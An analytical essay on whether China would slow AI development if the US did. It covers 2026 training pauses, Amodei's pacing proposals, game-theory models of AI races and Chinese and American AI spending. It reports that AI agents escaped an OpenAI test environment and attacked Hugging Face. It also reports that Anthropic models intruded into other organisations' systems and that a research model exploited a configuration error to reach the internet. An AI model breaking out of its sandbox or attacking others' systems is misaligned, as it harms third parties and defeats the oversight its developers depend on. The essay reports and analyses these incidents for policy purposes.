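# Would China slow its AI development if the West did? The commercial and military incentives

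## What would a Western slowdown be, and what would count as China slowing in response?

A Western slowdown means any deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI work in the United States and allied countries, whether companies choose it or a law requires it. A partial slowdown happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, paused or postponed parts of their training after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, after OpenAI's first pause and before Anthropic's delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down. The main objection to going further is that China would not follow. That objection is hard to judge because "slowing down" covers several American measures and several Chinese reactions, with different consequences.

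A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies first pretrain the model on enormous amounts of text and images, then use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Both stages use computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips. American and allied export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

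The best American models lead the best Chinese ones, by six or seven months according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. A company that is behind can progress more cheaply than the leader. It can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, adopt methods the leader has already paid to prove, or buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price. This is commonly called fast following, and ChinaTalk compares it to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Ideas also flow from Chinese developers to American ones, partly because several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

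The main Chinese developers are a mixed group of internet giants, start-ups and one phone maker:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a cheap open-weight model.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging and payments app WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models.
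- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, works on video and companion apps as well as language models.
- Xiaomi sells phones and electric cars and has a line of models named MiMo.

### The American slowdowns of 2026

The earliest was Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos model, which it held back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months over competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical software developer's blog Tech Trenches, quotes the remark.

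Pauses in training followed in the summer. In mid-July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) left an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had intruded into three organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Altman still expected to launch a new model soon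 and said the pause would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause covered its most capable models and, by the company's count, lasted 11 days, until 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the company blocked internet access before it restarted training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

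On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

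Anthropic's CEO also committed the company to an experimental delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Tech Trenches, it had released two models as recently as 9 November, so the pause cannot have been very old or very broad.

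Outsiders can check little of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, an objection Tech Trenches raises, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. The blog's author does believe the schedule moved, because Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in it would carry legal risk. The difficulty is greater for a foreign government, since Beijing has to believe that American restraint is real before it can respond with its own.

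### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he read as a warning. He feared that a swarm of agents with the same faults but more ability might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

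His remedy was "pacing", which means slowing capability improvements without stopping development. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would have time to confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He thought that now an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

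The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. This went further than an idea it had suggested earlier in the year, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. Scientific American reported that this mechanism would have required all the leading laboratories to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed.

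The November essay turned the plan into five principles for American law: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

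Several critics found this too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said nothing in the proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but did not trust Anthropic to act on it. He said its lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported both criticisms.

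### Which measures slow capability, and which only slow release?

Limits on compute directly affect capability. A government could cap the computing power used for training, or only the part that companies use for AI research. Capability would fall by less than the cut suggests because, as ChinaTalk notes, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. If each step takes four times the compute, a company that loses half its compute falls back half a step.

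Limits on using AI for AI research also slow capability gains. The simplest is a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, which delays every generation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei wants the law to set an initial period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long such measures would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout,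 would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week pretraining delay, which made the headlines, would postpone progress by two or three days, because research would continue while the training run waited. Lifland thinks this last figure is somewhat too low, and all the estimates have wide ranges. They also come from a model in which AI soon takes over AI research, so readers who doubt that premise have reason to give them less weight. The exact numbers are less believable than the finding that a short wait that recurs can matter more than a longer one that happens once.

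In his fifth principle, Amodei proposes blocking "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would slow capability if the regulator banned training, but not if it banned only sale. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that anyone can yet judge a model's future dangers well enough to run such a system. According to Common Dreams, they warn that companies could continue dangerously with "a stamp of approval".

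A company that only delays a model's public release still finishes it on time and can use it internally, including to help develop the next model. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. The delay does affect China, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model they have no access to. Most estimates of the lead also compare public release dates, so if American companies held their models back six months longer, China would appear to catch up even if nothing had changed inside the laboratories.

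A full pause stops frontier development for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which resemble the proposed ban in spirit. Such limits would cap capability without restricting how fast a company could approach the cap.

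### What China could do

Faced with any of these measures, Chinese AI development could go five ways:

- **Passive slowing.** Chinese progress slows because there is less to follow, though nobody in China decided to slow.
- **Chosen slowing by companies.** Chinese developers postpone training runs or hold new models back from research, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.
- **Chosen slowing by order of the state.** Beijing caps training, or makes companies wait for approval.
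- **No change.** Chinese progress continues at the pace it would have had anyway.
- **Speeding up.** Companies or the state put more into AI than they otherwise would have, perhaps because the lead now looks within reach.

Chinese companies might raise their spending in response to an American slowdown and still improve their models more slowly than before, because they had fewer new American models to learn from. Whether China appeared to have slowed would then depend on whether an observer measured budgets or test scores. Official statements from Beijing are evidence only about chosen slowing, since passive slowing would happen whatever Beijing said.

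Not every Chinese delay counts as a response, either. If a company postpones a training run because export controls have left it short of chips, it would have done so even if no American company had paused anything. Identifying a response requires comparing what China does with what it would have done if the United States had carried on at full speed, which nobody can observe directly.

### Not slowing and overtaking

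"China would not slow" is a claim about Chinese speed. "China would overtake" is a claim about position, and it depends on the size of the lead and on how far and for how long the United States slows. Suppose the lead is *L* months of progress at the normal pace, and that after the slowdown begins American and Chinese developers move at fractions *a* and *c* of that pace. After *t* months the lead is

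*L* − (*c* − *a*) × *t*.

If the United States has a seven-month lead and slows to half speed while China keeps its current pace, the United States is still one month ahead after a year, and China catches up after 14 months. China could therefore ignore a mild or short American slowdown and still not overtake the United States. Anthropic's six-week delay did not stop all American progress, but even if it had, the lead would have shrunk by at most about a month and a half.

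China could also slow a great deal and still catch up with the United States. If the United States stopped altogether and China dropped to half speed, China would draw level after 14 months.

How much this matters depends on how much time one thinks safety needs. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If a slowdown made American companies reach some critical level of capability a year later, and Chinese companies seven months behind them kept to their old pace, the Chinese would get there five months before the Americans. A slowdown on that scale therefore needs *c* to fall as well. ChinaTalk expects it to fall without any decision by China, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. Amodei relies more on active measures. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,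 2026) summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks a year or two of slowdown is nowhere near enough. If making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, no plausible lead over China would be long enough, and an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

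## When does one country's restraint lead its rival to slow down?

Lifland's plan, to pause first and negotiate with Beijing afterwards, would work only if American restraint gave China a reason to hold back. That depends on why China develops AI. If its motive is defensive, China develops AI because it fears what a rival could do with a lead. An American slowdown would remove some of that fear, so China could slow down too. If its motive is opportunity, China develops AI to gain a lead over its rival. An American slowdown would then be the best chance it is likely to get, and it would probably speed up. If its motive is independent of the rivalry, such as growth at home, the American pace doesn't affect its reasons for developing AI, and it would carry on as before.

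Governments usually have several motives at once, and outsiders would find them hard to tell apart. If the United States paused, a frightened China that was seven months behind might use the time to catch up instead of stopping too, because it would feel safe only once it was level. While it was catching up, it would look the same as a China that wanted to win. Outsiders could tell the two apart only after China had caught up, because only a frightened China would then slow down.

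Fear could also drive both countries. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". If each feels safe only when it is ahead, at least one of them will feel unsafe.

### Three games

Game theorists have simple models for this kind of problem. In the tables below, each country either slows down or races, meaning that it develops AI as fast as it can. Each country ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and each cell shows the American ranking first.

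In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other slows, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States slows unilaterally, China gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it races. Conditional restraint ("we slow for as long as you do") can do better if the game repeats and each side can see what the other is doing. If we treat the rankings as amounts and assume that one act of cheating ends the arrangement for good, a country that cheats gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round. Restraint then holds if each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. It fails if a single round of cheating could win the whole game, which is roughly what people fear from recursive self-improvement.

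In a stag hunt, both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together, unless one of them leaves to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, only distrust keeps the two countries from slowing down. Slowing alone is the worst outcome for either country, so each will race to be safe if it doubts that its rival will slow. Unilateral restraint can lead the rival to slow because it removes that doubt, and conditional restraint can work too.

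In deadlock, both countries prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In this case, China would race even if the United States slowed. It would also reject a perfectly verified agreement to slow down, because it would rather have both countries race than both slow.

A defensive motive tends to produce a stag hunt, while an opportunity motive produces a prisoner's dilemma or, if it is strong enough, deadlock. A China with an independent motive ranks the outcomes much as in deadlock, since it wants to go ahead regardless. If the United States slowed and China kept going, that would not show that China would refuse a deal, because China would also keep going in a prisoner's dilemma. Distinguishing a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock would require a serious offer with some means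 of checking compliance.

Checking whether a rival has slowed down is the difficult part. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, points out that the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

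The tables also treat the two countries as identical, although one is ahead. The column describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, in which the outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on the conditions, both sides pause, both race, or, much as in the stag hunt, both would rather pause but fear being cheated. In a fourth case, which the preprint calls "Subversion" and the tables leave out, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage. Americans who object to slowing down usually argue that this would happen. According to the column, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop.

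### Reassuring a frightened rival

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of how fear can start an arms race that nobody wants. It describes states that want only to be safe but frighten one another with whatever they do to protect themselves. This dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike.

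In cybersecurity, frontier AI can be used for both defense and attack. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, early access to the Mythos model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. Anthropic had given the model to selected partners so that they could repair their software, but a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted in the paper saw it as a weapon, writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

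In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis warned that the right response depends on the kind of opponent. Restraint calms a frightened state, which would arm faster if threatened, but it encourages an ambitious state, which threats would deter. A government that misjudges its rival therefore makes matters worse with either policy.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, treats the United States and China as frightened states and calls their arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. It argues that either government's belief that the other is ahead could matter more than who actually is. When one side is close to a decisive lead, a government that believes it is behind might be tempted to attack data centres, or Beijing might be tempted to act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If that is right, American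 restraint could make both countries safer even if China did not slow down at all. However, the essay assumes that fear is the main motive and offers little evidence from the Chinese side.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reassure an opponent, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). A country announces a small concession in advance and invites its rival to respond, but does not make the concession depend on a response. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a form the rival can check, and makes others even if the rival doesn't respond to the first. It can make a bigger concession next if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage instead, the country responds in proportion and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps enough strength to defend itself.

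Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay fit part of this description. Both are small and public, and the company asked China for nothing in return. But outsiders cannot check them, and a company cannot make promises for its government or its competitors. Amodei has also combined them with calls to keep advanced chips out of China. Lee told WYSO that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. Osgood would have told the Americans to keep their defences, but he would not have expected a rival to see goodwill in a policy designed to hold it back.

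Restraint might also spread by example. In his second essay, Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies soon take an interest in those practices. This may well work in San Francisco, where the companies compete for the same people, but companies in Beijing or Hangzhou have less of that incentive to follow Anthropic's example.

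### When racing risks a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race that can end in a shared disaster. Each of several competing teams has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that everyone avoids a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster.

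The danger grows with enmity between the teams and, in most versions of the model, with the number of teams. It shrinks when differences in capability matter more than differences in care, because a weak team then gains little by cutting corners. More surprisingly, teams take more risk when they know more about one another's capabilities and their own.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, a little algebra shows how careful the leader can be. Let Δ be its advantage in capability and *s* its level of care. To win, the follower has to lower its own care to just under *s* − Δ, which is also what winning that way is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

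*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can take more care when its lead is bigger, but has to take less when enmity is higher. Suppose the lead, Δ, is 0.3 and the enmity, *e*, is 0.5. The leader can choose a care level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it then increases its lead to 0.45 by measures that raise the follower's enmity to 0.9, it has to lower its care level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to 50%. These values are made up, but they show that widening a lead can make disaster more likely if it raises the rival's enmity enough.

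The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that there is one race with one winner, that the teams cannot make agreements, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the model, information about rivals does harm partly because the teams have no agreements it could help verify. The model also treats the follower's capability as fixed, whereas ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones.

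A government's choice can be put even more simply. It races when

*q* · *V* > *d* · *L*,

where *q* is the added chance of leading that it gets by racing, *V* the value of leading, *d* the added risk of disaster, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens (here *L* is not the lead in months). Take *V* = 100, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 1,000. Racing brings an expected gain of 50. If the government thinks racing adds 3 percentage points to the risk of disaster (*d* = 0.03), the expected loss is 30 and it races. If it thinks racing adds 6 points (*d* = 0.06), the expected loss is 60 and it slows down. The switch comes at *d* = 0.05.

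The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The answer depends on beliefs about *d*, and two sensible governments could easily disagree about whether it is 3% or 6% because nobody can measure it.

The same inequality shows how American restraint could affect China's choice. If Beijing values the lead mostly out of fear, a convincing American slowdown lowers *V*. If *V* falls from 100 to 40, the gain from racing falls to 20, and China slows down even at *d* = 0.03. If Beijing wants the lead for its own sake, the slowdown raises *q* instead. At *q* = 0.7 the gain is 70, and China races even at *d* = 0.06. An independent motive, such as growth at home, adds a benefit to the left-hand side that the United States cannot affect. If that benefit is worth another 20 to Beijing, China races at *d* = 0.06 whether or not anyone else does.

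China could take AI risk seriously and still believe that *d* is small, because *d* covers only the risk added by its own racing. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, describes roughly this attitude in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In her view, Beijing worries about AI but does not accept that Chinese progress is the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) goes further and argues that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, since they would otherwise be more worried about a rival one or two years ahead. People who do not believe in superintelligence will estimate a low *d*, but they should also expect to gain less from winning.

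### What the Americans expect

President Trump believes that slowing down would hand China the lead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in September (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that winning would help deal with the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter" (The New Indian Express). David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

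In terms of the inequality, Trump and Bessent set *V* extremely high, and Trump sets *d* close to zero. Anyone who shares those beliefs would race almost regardless of what China did, even if Beijing had promised to stop, so the case for racing depends less on China's behavior than it appears to. The same beliefs, held in Beijing, would also give China strong reason to race. They rest on the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume this if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

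Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, says in TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* that Congress cannot impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", but that it is fine if the companies want to slow down by themselves. This distinction is hard to defend, because China would gain just as much ground from a voluntary slowdown of the same size. The best case for it is that a company can restart training within days, while Congress may take years to repeal a law, but that is a reason to give the law an expiry date.

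Amodei agrees with Trump that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but he argues that the United States can use its existing lead to slow down. It can slow down only by as much as that lead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. This argument does not need China to slow down, and it holds even if Beijing's motive is pure opportunity. But the United States can use up the lead only once, and it is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, so he also wants to widen it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he believes chip restrictions, action against smuggling and better security could do so over the next three to five years. Anthropic's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments afraid to regulate, and that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage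 is large.

The point about neck-and-neck races agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who also found that a leader can be more careful when its lead is bigger. The claim about talks is weaker. If China felt it was falling behind, it might negotiate, but it might just as well refuse until it had caught up, and Anthropic gives no example of China negotiating for this reason. Bauschard asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and the answer again depends on its motive. If China is ambitious, export controls lower *q* and are a sensible precaution, but if it is frightened, it would see them as a reason to spend more. Kumari reports that Amodei recognises that any broad limit on the speed of AI would create an enormous incentive to cheat. He would therefore accept only agreements that either side can verify, or ones narrow enough that cheating would not bring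 a decisive military advantage.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever think their lead is large enough for the United States to slow down. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the country should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable pacing its AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

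Qian thinks better measurements would not end the worry that China is catching up, because that worry is only partly about measured capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up. They point to its engineers, electricity or data, but she thinks each matters less than it seems. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of advanced chips to run on it.

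A few conversations in Washington are weak evidence for a claim about American policy overall, and Anthropic did specify a lead of 12 to 24 months. But its paper presents that lead as something to secure and doesn't promise to slow down once it is reached. Wanting the largest possible lead can also be rational for someone who thinks losing would be a catastrophe. Qian's argument most weakens the promise of restraint later. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" means the slowdown never comes, and Beijing has no reason to wait for it.

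Others doubt that AI is an arms race at all. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of a race to advanced AI might be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice for everybody, so moving slowly can be the best choice even for someone acting alone. This corresponds to *d* above 0.05 in the worked example. Racing can therefore be a mistake even for a selfish government, but her argument is not evidence that Beijing or Washington believes the danger is that great.

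Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China since 2017 to ask for contracts and lighter regulation. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of the companies, but their argument may still be correct even though it serves their interests.

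Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said in a panel discussion published in *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) that the US and China are in a "diffusion marathon", a long contest to spread AI through the economy, rather than a sprint to the most powerful model. Graham Webster of Stanford argues in *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* (Transpacifica) that each country is ahead for some users, because Chinese open-weight models can do jobs that require running a model without its developer's permission.

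If Ding and Webster are right, an American slowdown would harm the United States less than Trump fears, but that doesn't mean China would slow down too. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would have little reason to change course just because American companies had postponed a training run.

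## What drives companies to invest in AI in China, compared with the United States?

Whether China would follow an American slowdown depends partly on why a few companies invest in AI. The state contributes funds and subsidies, but companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance decide how many chips to order and which models to train, and they must satisfy customers, lenders and shareholders. An American slowdown would change little for them if they invest because customers pay for AI, but it could change a lot if they invest to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

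### How much the companies spend

The most comparable public figure is capital expenditure, a company's spending on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta together spent $207 billion between July and September 2026, mostly on chips and data centres, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for the whole of 2026 at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion planned in January.

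The table compares these four companies with four Chinese ones. Its figures for Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses come from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Alibaba's and Baidu's figures come from their results (2026), Tencent's from 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026), and ByteDance's from City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after operating costs and investment. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar.

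| Company | Capital spending, July–Sept 2026 | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue (growth on a year earlier) | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8bn | −$33.5bn | $46bn (+39%) | $220bn in 2026 |
| Alphabet | over $50bn | −$9.1bn | $30.7bn (+103%) | $195–205bn in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | $33.2bn (+48%) | $170bn in 2026 |
| Meta | $35bn | −$2.1bn | – | $135–145bn in 2026 |
| Tencent | $12.2bn | −$10.3bn | (+35%) | near the 2026 peak through 2027 |
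| Alibaba | $7.5bn | −$5.1bn | $9.1bn (+53%) | over $56bn in three years |
| ByteDance | private | private | private | up to $70bn in three years |
| Baidu | – | – | $1.2bn (+94%) | – |

Tencent and Alibaba together spent just under $20 billion in the quarter, less than a tenth of the American total. ByteDance spends on a similar scale but publishes no accounts. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company had raised its budget for the year by at least a quarter and would spend a larger share of it on Chinese chips. The Financial Times had put the earlier plan at 160 billion yuan, so the new one would be at least 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of $70 billion over three years, and the two figures probably cover different spending. Even with ByteDance included at the higher rate, the American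 companies spend between seven and eight times as much as the three Chinese companies combined.

Relative to their size, though, some Chinese companies are investing as heavily as American ones. Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their quarterly revenue into infrastructure, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba's share was 19%, but most of its revenue comes from retail.

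The growth rates can mislead. Tencent's capital spending rose 527% from a year earlier, but from a quarterly base of only about 13 billion yuan. Equipment is also expensive at the moment, so some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Alibaba gives more expensive chip components as one reason for its own spending increase. Salaries, however, are lower in China. Qian puts pay at leading Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of the American level, so the money they spend on staff goes further than the dollar amount suggests.

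### Who pays for it

The four American giants have mostly paid for their data centres out of their existing businesses. According to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, their operations brought in $498 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and they invested $496.7 billion. That leaves almost no cash to spare, and they have begun to raise money from investors. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

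The Chinese giants also pay for AI with profits from older businesses, and the spending is straining their finances too. ByteDance's net profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue rose by about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Its net margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7%, and it recently borrowed around $30 billion from banks, its largest loan ever (凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026)). Tencent went from 58 billion yuan of net cash in June to 14 billion of net debt in September. Alibaba raised HK$80 billion in August by selling new shares and promised to spend all of it on AI.

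None of these companies is about to run out of money. Alibaba has 488 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, enough to cover outflows at last quarter's rate for about three and a half years. But its main source of profit is online shopping, where its revenue from Chinese merchants' fees and advertising fell by 5%. Weak consumer spending in China could slow Alibaba's AI programme even if American AI companies changed nothing.

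The start-ups have no such businesses to support them. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024, the last full year their prospectuses cover, Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million), and MiniMax had revenue of about $30 million. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, roughly fifty times their combined total.

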